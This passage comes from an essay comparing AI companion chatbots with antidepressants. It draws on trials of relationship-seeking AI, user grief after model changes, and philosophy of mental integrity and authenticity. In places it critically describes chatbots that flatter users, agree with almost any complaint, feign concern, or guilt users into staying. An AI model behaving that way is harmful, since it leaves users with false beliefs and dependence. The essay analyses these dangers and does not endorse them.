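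At the end, participants could either leave at once or spend some extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. This is a useful check because it cost them something. However, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because so many said goodbye to the coldest version. (It went badly for some of them: about 16% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.)

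The researchers then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanted the AI more | Wanted the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the AI more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked the AI less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less resemble smokers who no longer enjoy cigarettes. This pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one. When people also talked about their emotional lives, as they usually would with a companion, the estimated difference was about nine percentage points.

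This result doesn't show that nearly a quarter of users become addicted. People were counted in this group even if their sadness rose only slightly and their enjoyment fell only slightly, and many of those who used a cold and formal AI were counted too. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of craving, since people are sad when a holiday ends. Using the chatbot longer than intended, or trying and failing to cut down, would be better evidence of addiction, but the trial couldn't show either because the researchers set the timetable.

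In this trial, attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. With alcohol, by contrast, heavier use generally means more dependence. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models from various companies and found that a typical one from 2025 behaved like their model at a dose of about 0.3. So a chatbot does not have to be extremely affectionate to encourage attachment, and ordinary assistants may already be quite close to the dose that encourages it most.

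Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month. Their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 of a standard deviation in either direction. The researchers calculated emotional health mainly from questions about wellbeing, anxiety and depression. People who discussed their emotional lives ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed policy.

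All of these comparisons are between people who used some version of the AI for a month. To isolate the effect of a month of use, Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with 1,506 others who had only one session. Those who had spent the month discussing policy had better emotional health than the single-session group, whereas those who had discussed their feelings did not. People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single session, so we can't tell whether repeated use caused either difference.

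### What happened when companions changed

Some companies have withdrawn a companion from people who had chosen it and used it for much longer than a month. In February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some took this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but retired it from ChatGPT in 2026.

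*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else." Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope." People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most users, and those who use such words may not have a clinical condition.

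People mourned after the Replika update even though the app still worked. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) offers an explanation. We judge whether someone is still the same person largely by their personality, memories and moral character, so if a partner's behaviour in intimate moments changes overnight, it can feel as if a stranger has taken the partner's place.

Several researchers compare these reactions to withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief and anger over Replika as similar to withdrawal, though not something a clinician could diagnose. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a person in withdrawal from an SSRI gets relief from the same molecule under any brand name, while many of GPT-4o's users did not want a substitute. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant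 social events* quotes one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users seem to have lost something particular, as bereaved people do.

Some people responded by demanding rights and fair treatment. In the research The Decoder describes, people who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more likely to make these demands, but no more likely to write about grief or attachment. The sample was small, but some of the anger may be what any customers would feel if a company took away something they had paid for. Other people leave, whereas we would expect someone with a craving to stay. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches damaged trust so badly that some of them gave up the relationship.

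### Is it addiction?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. They concluded that the studies had established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026).

Attachment and addiction both have strict definitions. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking someone's company is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction requires that people lose control of a habit, let it crowd out the rest of their lives, or continue it despite harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet that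 definition. Even the trial by Kirk and colleagues would not fully establish attachment, because it measured sadness at parting and a wish to talk over problems between sessions, but not whether the AI made anyone more confident about exploring the world.

The review covers only 12 studies, and the researchers no longer had the records of their original search. They showed only that nobody has demonstrated chatbot addiction, not that it is unreal. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, separately reviewed 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and rated the evidence as moderate in only six and weaker in the other 16.

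Other researchers are more willing to talk about addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that addiction is a useful framework, partly because intensive chatbot use may destabilise people who are vulnerable to psychosis. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. Failed attempts to quit are better evidence of addiction than grief is. These posts show that some people have the problem, but not how common it is, because people who post about being addicted don't represent users in general.

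A much larger study shows that how common dependence appears to be depends heavily on how it is defined. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from Reddit and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. One sign, using the companion to change one's mood, appeared in 38% of the cases where the AI acted as a romantic partner. By that standard, any successful mood enhancer would look addictive, including tea. Disruption of the person's life, a much more serious sign, was most noticeable where the AI acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%) rather than a romantic partner, which suggests that romance may be a poor guide to who is in trouble.

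On present evidence, chatbots can produce something like tolerance, and losing one can cause distress. Some users seem to experience craving, but nobody knows how many. SSRIs, by contrast, can cause well-documented physical withdrawal, but there is little sign that they cause craving.

### Is dependence bad in itself?

People depend on their friends, and someone with diabetes may depend on insulin for life, but we don't usually think either kind of dependence needs to be cured. According to Boles, De Freitas says attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. Grief over a lost AI companion is weak evidence that the companion was bad for someone, because people also grieve for good friends.

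Wanting something more while enjoying it less is not always a problem either. A woman may visit her father more often as his dementia worsens, even though the visits get harder, because she has reasons other than enjoyment. It matters, then, whether the 23% in the trial had a comparable reason. Kirk and colleagues point out that in healthy long-term relationships the excitement fades but the attachment deepens and does people good. In their trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and their emotional health did not benefit. On average, then, they lacked the usual reasons for staying in a relationship. But these participants had not chosen their chatbot, and someone who has used the same companion by choice for two years may get more from it.

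Depending on insulin is acceptable because it works well enough to justify needing it, and the same test can be applied to mood drugs and chatbots. An SSRI often passes for a patient who has recovered from depression, but probably not for Larry. For an AI companion, the answer may depend on what other support the person has. Turning to a chatbot is sensible for someone who is miserable and has nobody to ring, but less so if they have nobody to ring because they have spent a year turning to the chatbot. Shi and colleagues found a shift towards confiding in AI, which makes this a reasonable worry. The researcher Linnea Laestadius told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries an "incredible risk of dependency." Friends get tired, disagree and need help themselves, which can be annoying but probably also stops people from relying too heavily on any one friend.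 A chatbot has no such limits unless its designers add them, and Harvard reports that some companion apps instead make users feel guilty for leaving.

De Freitas sees the main risk in what the company might do. Someone who relies on fluoxetine can buy it from several manufacturers and, with a doctor's help, reduce the dose gradually. Only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o, and Replika's users had no chance to taper off. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for relationships with chatbots to end. So if one person relied on a pill and another relied equally on a companion, with the same benefit, the second would be taking the bigger risk.

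## Does it matter whether a mood is changed by a chemical or by words?

Comparing a pill with a companion assumes that the same standards apply to both. Many people would disagree, because they think it matters that one works by chemistry and the other by words. In *Psychotropic hedonism vs pharmacological Calvinism* (1972), the American psychiatrist Gerald Klerman called part of this attitude "pharmacological Calvinism", the suspicion that a drug which makes people feel good must be bad. He was writing when psychiatrists had broadened the definition of mental illness and many more people were asking them for help. Stein (2012), in *Psychopharmacological enhancement*, contrasts this suspicion with the opposite bias, "psychotropic utopianism", which dwells on the benefits of enhancement.

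Pharmacological Calvinists usually do not object to talking a person into a better mood, which is what a chatbot does, so unease about AI comfort cannot be quite the same prejudice. But there may be a related prejudice against comfort that comes too easily. Suppose researchers showed that an evening with an AI companion eases loneliness, creates no dependence and takes no time from friends. Someone who still found the comfort shameful, but saw nothing wrong with a hot bath, would need to explain the difference. Most critics of AI companions, however, worry about dependence and lost human contact, and evidence could change their minds.

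Veatch (1977) made a similar point about drugs for anxiety. A person can have grave doubts about these drugs and be enthusiastic about others, so the doubts need not come from a general hostility to drugs. He also thought it a mistake to expect more pharmacological data to show whether someone is choosing a drug properly, because the choice depends on values as well as facts. Calling critics Calvinists therefore doesn't answer their objections. They may have a good argument that it matters how a mood is changed, and the best way to find out is to start with a philosopher who thinks it doesn't.

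### The parity principle

Neil Levy defends the parity principle, which holds that the means someone uses to change a mind (their own or another person's) are morally irrelevant, and only the effects on the person matter. If a pill and a pep talk leave someone equally cheerful, clear-headed and in control, then by this principle we should judge them alike. Loss of control is also an effect, so a change that cheers someone up can still be wrong.

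Levy's argument draws on the extended mind thesis, the claim that a person's mind can include things outside the skull. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated it with a man called Otto, who uses a notebook the way other people use memory. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the skull is not an important moral boundary. Levy therefore argues in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal.

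Heinrichs (2017) quotes Levy's two versions of the principle in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*. In the strong version, the mind extends into the environment, so altering the external props someone thinks with is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. In the weak version, the two are on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to altering the brain also apply to altering the props.

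The strong version has odd consequences. If a companion that someone confides in every day counts as part of that person's mind, then Replika's maker did something comparable to brain surgery on its users when it removed erotic roleplay overnight. Neither Levy nor Heinrichs discusses this case, but Heinrichs has similar doubts. He asks whether taking Otto's notebook would really be as bad as destroying the part of Otto's brain that remembers to use it. He also points out that the strong version assumes, without stating it, that everything which contributes to a mind deserves the same moral protection. Someone could accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still reject that assumption, if only because notebooks are easier to replace. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

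The weak version is more useful here, and it does not require a theory of where the mind ends. We state our reason for objecting to a mood drug, then check whether it also applies to the chatbot. Physical risk, for example, mostly doesn't apply. Levy, as Heinrichs notes, accepts that a low-risk procedure is better than a high-risk one with the same effect. A chatbot therefore has an advantage over a drug that causes sexual problems, but the advantage comes from the lower risk rather than from the use of words.

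### Massage, chocolate and brain chemistry

*The Medicalization of Love* (Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu, 2015) offers another argument for treating the means alike. It discusses drugs that might strengthen a couple's attachment, but the reasoning also applies to mood drugs. Massage, sex, an adventure together and couples therapy all release chemicals such as oxytocin and dopamine in the brain. Hardly anyone thinks a couple's love becomes less authentic when they do these things deliberately to improve their relationship. Earp and colleagues then imagine a counsellor who gives a married couple oxytocin nasal spray during sessions, with their informed consent. They see no special moral problem in producing the same chemistry this way, particularly when the couple are also doing the ordinary work of counselling.

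Earp and colleagues also quote Matthis Synofzik, who observes that people relieve a low mood by running, sunbathing or eating chocolate, even when the cause is social or psychological. Physical remedies for non-physical problems are therefore not unusual. Earp and colleagues conclude that the type of intervention matters less than whether it improves people's wellbeing, all things considered.

Altering brain chemistry is not in itself a reason to reject a mood drug, since a kind word or a chatbot's reply alters it too. But it doesn't follow that every route to the same chemistry is equally good. Lisa may value a massage partly because John took the trouble to give it, and the spray involves no such trouble. Earp and colleagues allow for this, because they claim only that the means matter less than wellbeing, whereas Levy calls the means irrelevant.

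### Treating a person as a mechanism

Carol Freedman's essay "Aspirin for the Mind?" offers a reason to think that the means do matter. In her view, drugs treat a person as a mechanism, while talk addresses a reasoner. The comparison with aspirin helps to explain this. Nobody asks whether a headache is justified, so there is nothing wrong with simply getting rid of it. But we can ask a man who is furious with his boss what he is angry about and whether the boss deserves it. If we give him reasons, he may change his mind and calm down as a result. If we give him a pill, he calms down without having considered anything. (Guy Kahane, whose account of reasons for feeling comes later, says that a person whom a pill makes happy merely conforms to reasons for happiness instead of responding to them.)

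Robert Sparrow draws the same contrast in the debate about whether drugs could make people morally better. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* reports his view that someone who reads Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgmental, whereas someone who takes a pill only has their sentiments altered. The article replies with the case of someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that helps them learn from the book. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks drugs and reasons exclude each other. Similarly, a man too angry to listen might take something to calm down and then think properly about what his boss did.

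Perring (2008), in *Worries about Psychotropic Medication*, considers a cruder version of the objection, that people who take psychiatric drugs treat themselves like machines, and thinks it is weak. If swallowing a foreign substance were dehumanising in itself, eating would be too, and if the trouble is that the substance is manufactured, the objection would apply to all modern medicine. He suggests that critics should object to artificial self-manipulation only where it reduces a person's autonomy or authenticity. They then have to explain how it does so without just repeating that the person is treating themselves as an object, and Perring admits he does not know how they could.

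Freedman's version is better because it identifies what is missing, which is reasons. But it does not show that taking a pill is wrong. Someone who takes a mood drug after weighing the evidence is still reasoning about their own life, as is someone who drinks coffee before a dull meeting. The objection has more force against habitually using drugs in place of thought, or against a doctor who prescribes them without asking what the patient is upset about. It is also not an objection to artificial comfort as such, which matters for AI because a chatbot is at least as artificial as Prozac but can give reasons.

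### Direct and indirect interventions

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who write about law, are more concerned with what other people may do to us. They call an intervention direct if it bypasses a person's psychological capacities, as a drug slipped into a drink does, and indirect if the person takes it in through perception and thought, as with an argument. As Levy summarises their view, people have less control over the mental states that direct interventions produce, and those states reflect less of who they really are.

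In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) develop the case for such a right, though they don't commit themselves to it. In one example, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly puts a mild, fast-acting antidepressant in his coffee. In another, the customer looks wheezy and the barista secretly adds an asthma drug. Both drugs enter the body in the same way and do some good. Douglas and Forsberg think giving him the antidepressant is the more serious wrong, or at least a different kind of wrong, because it also interferes with his mind.

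The interference need not involve a substance. They also imagine a housemate who sneaks in at night and eases the pain of a sleeper's sore leg by holding magnets just above the sleeper's head. She still acts wrongly, even though she touches nothing and the pain eases. But they doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument could violate a right of this kind, even if it changes the person's mind a great deal. They point out that the means matter for bodies too, since making someone retch by telling a disgusting story does not violate that person's body, but doing it by spiking a drink does.

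The disgusting story looks like a counterexample to parity, since the bodily result is the same and only the means differ. Levy could answer that the effects also differ, because the listener can cover their ears or leave the room. He actually replies to Bublitz and Merkel that an influence can pass through a person's psychology without giving them any more control than a direct one would. He adds that indirect influences now threaten our autonomy far more often, and far more deeply, than direct ones, and concludes that the distinction is not even a useful rule of thumb. He is surely right that few people have their drinks spiked while nearly everyone sees advertisements, but frequency alone cannot show that an advertisement is as bad as a spiked drink.

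Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, draws the line in a more promising place. He argues for a right against some actions that change our mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Secretly drugging someone is the clearest violation, but he thinks some psychological methods are violations too, including subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which give players random prizes and so condition them to keep playing. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* goes further by defending a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which would protect us against all "nonrational" interventions. That may be too broad unless it makes an exception for ordinary nonrational influences such as hugs.

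These rights concern influence without consent. Larry, the car salesman, would violate nobody's rights by choosing to take fluoxetine. The question for AI is therefore what a user has agreed to. Someone who opens a chatbot to talk about a bad day has agreed to a conversation, but not necessarily to every method the chatbot might use on them.

### Does a chatbot offer reasons?

An AI conversation seems to change mood by giving reasons. A student who has failed an exam can read that a single result rarely ends a career, consider whether this is true in medicine, and reply that it isn't. The student also has to take part. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer, "Moral Enhancement"* describes a distinction between active interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which works only if the patient makes an effort over time, and passive ones such as deep brain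 stimulation, which requires very little effort. Arguing with a chatbot about one's prospects is active in this sense, but complaining to it and receiving praise is little more active than swallowing a pill.

But a conversation can also affect people through tone. A friend's warm tone is at least evidence of goodwill, which is a reason to feel less alone. In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, researchers set the chatbot's warmth with a number, yet people were sadder about parting from the warmer (and probably more flattering) versions.

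Timing is another way to influence someone without giving them reasons. If a companion app sends an affectionate message at eleven at night, when the user is usually alone, the message will probably have more effect than it would have had at noon, though it is no truer. Friends also choose their moments, and we are often grateful that they do. We need to know more about why the sender chose that moment before we can call the timing suspect.

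Flattery is the most difficult case because it does work through reasoning. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether an email he sent to a colleague was too harsh, and the chatbot replies that it was firm but fair. He takes this as evidence and stops worrying. His reasoning is sound, but if the chatbot would have said the same about a cruel email, the evidence is worthless. So we have to ask not only whether an influence bypasses the user's capacities, as Bublitz and Merkel do, but also whether the reply would have been different if the facts had been different. (This extends Douglas's idea to chatbots, and is not something he says himself.) Complaints in the Elon survey about excessive agreement suggest that flattery of this kind is not rare.

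### One sad evening

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother on the phone. He forgot their mother's birthday and she called him selfish, which was partly fair and partly cruel. She is sad all evening, but by bedtime one of four things has made her feel better.

She might have taken a pill, though it would have to be an imaginary one, because a single dose of a real antidepressant does not lift a healthy person's mood. The pill would have worked as well whether she had been cruel or reasonable. It would not have changed what she believes about her brother, and she would know why she felt better.

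Or she might have gone to see a friend, who makes tea, puts an arm round her and asks exactly what she said. The friend has known the brother for years and thinks he is probably ashamed about the birthday and hurt by the insult. She suggests ringing him tomorrow. Like the pill, the tea and the arm are not arguments, but the friend also gives reasons, which would have been different if the woman had said something different.

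If she turns to a chatbot, it has only her side of the story. It might ask the same question as the friend and suggest an apology. Or it might tell her that her anger was understandable and that she was right to set a boundary. Either reply could make her feel better by bedtime.

Finally, she might have put on some music and let the app choose. It plays slow, increasingly gentle songs, and after an hour she feels calmer. The app has no information about the quarrel, and the songs would have soothed her just as well if she had been entirely in the wrong.

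A rule that separates chemicals from everything else would group a friend, a chatbot and a playlist together, apart from a pill. If we instead ask whether each one changes a person's mood by giving her reasons to feel differently, the playlist belongs with the pill, because neither does. If the pill is safe and she chose it freely, it is hard to see why it would be worse than the playlist. It is better in one respect, because she took it to change her mood, whereas she may never notice that the choice of songs changed her mood.

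The differences between the four evenings are clearer the next morning. After the pill or the playlist, she still has a quarrel to deal with, perhaps with a clearer head. After seeing the friend, she has a reason to ring her brother. After the flattering reply, she may wrongly believe she has nothing to apologise for, which could make that evening the worst of the four for her, even though it involved the most reasoning. This judgement is compatible with Levy's principle that we should look at how an intervention affects a person, since a false belief about her brother is an effect.

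### Differences between drugs and AI systems

Even if changing a mood with chemicals is no worse than changing it with words, drugs and AI systems still differ in three ways. These differences apply mainly to chatbots, though recommender systems also adapt to their users.

Words can change a mood by making claims, which a drug such as fluoxetine can't do. If someone thinks that nobody likes them, a chatbot can offer evidence against this by pointing out that they mentioned two friends an hour ago. The user can also ask for the chatbot's grounds and reject them. But a claim can be false, and a false claim may do harm long after the comfort has worn off. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about his book, Douglas imagines someone whose gloom lifts after a secret dose in their coffee and who then develops a passion for model trains. He isn't sure whether such knock-on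 effects make the interference worse. They are harder to set aside with a chatbot, because it often lifts a mood by changing a belief, and people act on their beliefs.

A chatbot also adapts each reply to what the user has just written, whereas a drug stays the same, whether or not it helps, until the patient or a doctor changes the dose. This is an advantage when a joke has hurt someone and the chatbot can drop the subject, as a good comforter would. But replies can also drift towards whatever the person responds to most, including agreement, and continued adjustment may expose a weakness that a fixed dose would not. On balance, this adaptability counts against AI whenever the system adjusts to something other than the user's good. It also makes trials harder to interpret, since two people who use the same chatbot for a month may have had very different treatments.

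The remaining difference is that relationship-seeking AI is designed to act as if it cares, and a capsule is not. This counts mostly against the AI. If a user feels heard because they believe someone is concerned about them, the comfort may depend on a mistake. Many users know they are talking to software, and they may enjoy its expressions of concern as a reader enjoys a character in a novel. But a user who half believes the concern is real can also feel guilty about leaving, and some companion apps encourage that guilt.

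Designers could do more about this last difference than about the others. A chatbot can't talk about someone's life without making claims that might be false, and it can't hold a conversation without adapting, but it doesn't have to say that it missed the user. Relationship-seeking had no measurable benefit for emotional health in the UK trial, so users would probably lose very little if a company dropped the pretence, though some might stop using the chatbot.

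## Is an artificially improved mood still one's own?

Someone who thinks that improving one's mood with a pill is no worse than doing it with music may still wonder whether the resulting mood is one's own. Tess said she was not herself without Prozac, although she had lived without it for more than thirty years. The President's Council on Bioethics raised the opposite worry in 2003, warning that people who use such drugs risk "turning into someone else." Both worries are about authenticity, or being true to oneself.

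Taken literally, the Council's worry is mistaken, since a woman who starts taking Prozac is still the same individual. In *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2013) separates the question of what makes someone the same individual over time from the question of which characteristics make her the particular person she is. Mood drugs raise the second question, and philosophers disagree about whether her own opinion settles it.

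### Finding a self or making one

On one account, each person has a true self, a set of traits that help define who she is whether or not she approves of them. Being authentic means expressing those traits, or at least not getting rid of them to make life easier. The idea goes back to the Romantics. Erler's encyclopedia entry *Authenticity* (2014) quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's summary of it: "there is a certain way of being human that is my way." The true self does not have to be inborn or fixed. Erler describes a woman who has spent years making herself honest and whose new friends press her to give that up. She could betray herself by giving in, even though she chose to become honest.

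People have used the idea of a true self to argue both for and against mood drugs. Erik Parens, in an essay in *Prozac as a Way of Life* (2016), describes an advertisement for Paxil (paroxetine) in which a man struggles to get out of a block of stone and, on the next page, stands free. The advertisement implies that the drug reveals the real person. Critics who also believe in a true self think the drug covers it up.

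David DeGrazia doubts that people have a finished self to discover. In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), he argues that people can be true to themselves while transforming themselves, because deciding who to become is part of being human. Suppose a woman has always been gloomy, sees no value in her gloom and takes a drug to remove it. On DeGrazia's view, the gloom was never part of her identity in the sense that matters, because she did not identify with it, so losing it does not betray who she is. In a later paper, he argues that objections like the Council's largely fail once identity is clearly understood.

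DeGrazia does not approve of every change, however. A project of self-creation has to be honest, which rules out his example of a boy from the East Coast who puts on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana. It also has to be autonomous. As Erler reports the definition, a person does something autonomously if she meets three conditions:

1. She does it because she prefers to do it.
2. She has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, even if she isn't thinking about it at the time.
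3. She does not identify with it mainly because of influences that she would, on careful reflection, consider alienating.

A smoker who hates her craving fails the second condition. A man who has happily obeyed a guru for ten years may meet the first two, but he fails the third if he would be appalled to learn how the guru had influenced him.

### Cases that trouble each account

Kramer begins *Listening to Prozac* with Sam, an architect who liked pornographic films and insisted that his wife watch them with him. Sam became depressed, took Prozac and recovered, but lost his interest in pornography. This bothered him, because a taste he had defended for years now looked like part of an illness. Someone who believes in a true self has to say that the drug either freed Sam or suppressed him, and it is hard to see how they could find out which. They may decide based on what they think of pornography.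 Erler cites research suggesting that people's moral views affect what they consider to be someone's true self.

Erler also imagines a healthy man who has taken Prozac since childhood. He is confident and resilient, but would become sensitive and vulnerable if he stopped. Erler is prepared to accept that the man's true self is the one on Prozac, though many people would say that stopping would reveal who he really is. Erler sees no reason to rank traits the man might have without the drug above those he has always had. A critic could answer that the true self appears only in normal conditions. But if "normal" means untouched by civilisation, most of anyone's personality is inauthentic, and if it just means "without Prozac", the critic has assumed the conclusion. Erler seems right, but this makes his position less distinctive, because if a drug can help to build a true self, finding oneself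 is not so different from making oneself.

Another of Erler's cases, a hypothetical one, is a problem for the self-creation account. A gay man in a religious group that condemns homosexuality undergoes a treatment that makes him heterosexual. (Real attempts to do this don't work and tend to cause psychological harm.) He wants the change wholeheartedly and is open about it, so he appears to meet DeGrazia's conditions. Yet many people would say he has betrayed something important about himself.

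DeGrazia could reply that the man would reject his group's influence if he thought about it carefully. Erler therefore adds that the man comes from a tolerant family and adopted his beliefs freely as an adult. Huang (2015), in *Authenticity, Autonomy, and Enhancement*, argues that DeGrazia's account of autonomy neglects rationality and the ability to correct oneself, which may be the underlying weakness. If a group has also influenced how someone reflects, he may find nothing wrong however long he reflects.

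### An ideal that both sides share

Parens thinks people exaggerate this disagreement. In *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005), he argues that critics and supporters of enhancement both want people to be authentic but prefer different understandings of authenticity. According to the Hastings Center's *Shaping Our Selves* (2014), an announcement of his later book, enthusiasts think humans are creators whose job is to transform themselves, while critics think humans are creatures who should learn to affirm what they already are. Hauskeller (2014), reviewing the book, calls these the "creativity stance" and the "gratitude stance." Most people take both: a father may tell his daughter to make something of herself and, a week later, not to change for anyone.

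Kramer does the same, according to Parens. He often writes as though Prozac uncovers a patient's real self, but he switches when he worries that it might be making women conform to current fashion. One of his patients, a nurse called Julia, was such a perfectionist that she was constantly angry with her husband and children. Kramer recalls that his German-born female relatives prized perfectionism, so he asks whether he is treating a problem or a trait that has gone out of style. His main answer is that Prozac frees people to remake themselves as they see fit, and that it got Julia out of the house and into work. Parens is not reassured, because a new technology can influence what people choose even when nobody forces them to use it.

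Parens's argument helps explain why the debate has lasted so long, but it would not tell Julia whether to take the drug. As *Authenticity* points out, DeGrazia accepts that people can discover what they value, and some believers in a true self accept that people can partly shape it. They still disagree about whether a trait that someone rejects can be part of who she is, and Parens's argument does not settle that.

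### Feeling like oneself

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer starts from some patients' reports that they feel like themselves for the first time in their lives on an antidepressant. She argues that an emotion is authentic if the person who has it recognises it as her own and identifies with it, whatever caused it. If a pill makes a man proud, he can't tell from the feeling itself what caused it. A good mood can still fail Kraemer's test. Peter Kramer's patient Philip felt better than well on Prozac and hated it, because he thought his bitterness about his youth was legitimate. He felt phony for six months and was relieved to stop. Kraemer treats whether an emotion is reasonable as a separate question.

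Kraemer's view takes patients seriously, but a feeling of authenticity establishes little beyond how the patient feels. Tess felt like herself on imipramine and later did not, in what may have been the same state. On Kraemer's view, both reports can be correct because each describes how Tess felt at the time, so the view doesn't help someone decide which state to return to.

Erler agrees that the traits a drug produces need not be fake. They may last only as long as the person takes it, but a runner's good mood also depends on continuing to run. He thinks the better question is whether someone has lost a trait worth keeping. A modest friend may become more assertive on Prozac and be just as reasonable as before, but both we and she could still regret the loss of her modesty, even if she chose the drug freely and for good reasons. This version of the objection is the easiest to apply to AI,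 because we can ask what a person has lost without first proving that she has a true self.

### Is the change a considered project?

DeGrazia was defending people who decide to take Prozac, so applying his conditions to AI systems is an inference. Some users would easily meet those conditions. For example, a timid man who spends three months practising disagreement with a chatbot because he wants to stop giving in to people is engaged in self-creation as much as anyone on an antidepressant. He may be more involved in it, since he does the practising.

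Routine use is different because it can change someone in ways she didn't intend. Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot after work most evenings. She wants to do this and is happy to want it, so each conversation meets DeGrazia's first two conditions. The chatbot usually takes her side, and after eight months she has become quicker to feel wronged. She never chose to become touchier and may not know that she has. DeGrazia's defence of self-creation doesn't cover this change, because it was not a project of hers.

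That alone doesn't make the change inauthentic. People often become more patient after having children, though hardly anyone has children for that purpose. We can still apply the third condition and ask whether she would find the influence alienating on careful reflection. She might decide that the chatbot helped her stand up for herself. But she would probably mind if she learned that it would have agreed with almost any complaint.

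Someone whose mood has changed over months of watching an automatic feed is less able to tell whether the mood is his own. The woman can reread her conversations, but he sees only the videos the system chose, not the ones it passed over or the prediction about him that explains the choice. DeGrazia's condition concerns what the user would think, so his new mood might meet it without his knowing. In practice, neither he nor anyone close to him has the information to judge, so he can't claim the mood as his own project the way a Prozac user can.

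### Affective self-alienation

Careful reflection also requires some distance from the feelings in question. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm, affective self-alienation, that would make this distance hard to get. It occurs when a person's emotional responses gradually become disconnected from her own history of valuing things and come to reflect how an AI system has shaped them, while still feeling like her own.

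Ifländer and colleagues compare an artificially improved mood to adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what their circumstances allow. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Usually, a person's preferences change in response to changes in her options, beliefs or social constraints, but the researchers think an AI system can act on the feelings themselves, through both chatbots and recommendation feeds.

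The change is hard to notice because emotions help to direct attention. A man who used to feel a pang when an old friend sounded flat on the phone, and would ask what was wrong, might no longer feel it after a year of easy conversation with an AI companion. He would care less about his friend, but he would also have stopped noticing his friend's flat tone, so nothing would prompt him to wonder what had changed. Philip knew that something was wrong, but this man would feel entirely like himself, and by Kraemer's standard his emotions would be authentic.

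Ifländer and colleagues propose a concept but have not measured how often this happens. The closest evidence concerns narrower changes. They cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people who had talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. That could be a first step towards self-alienation. The shift towards confiding in AI that Shi and colleagues found could be another, though people may have good reasons to confide in AI.

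The definition also has a problem, because losing touch with one's emotional history is sometimes an improvement. A man who has always looked down on his wife's job might become more respectful after a chatbot repeatedly asks him how she sees it. His new responses would reflect the chatbot's influence and feel natural to him, yet few people would call this a harm. Ifländer and colleagues therefore need another standard, such as whether the change leaves a person less able to judge and manage her own emotions. Their broader definition of affective harm does include this kind of damage.

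It would also be difficult to test for. If feeling fine is no evidence that a user is fine, no user can show that she is unharmed, so we should be cautious about applying the label to particular people. Ifländer and colleagues accept that researchers can't rely only on what users say at the time. Researchers could ask people to write down what matters to them before they start using a companion, then show them the list a year later. Besides providing evidence, the list would give users something to reflect on that the companion had not influenced. Researchers could also ask users' friends.

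### Don't families do the same?

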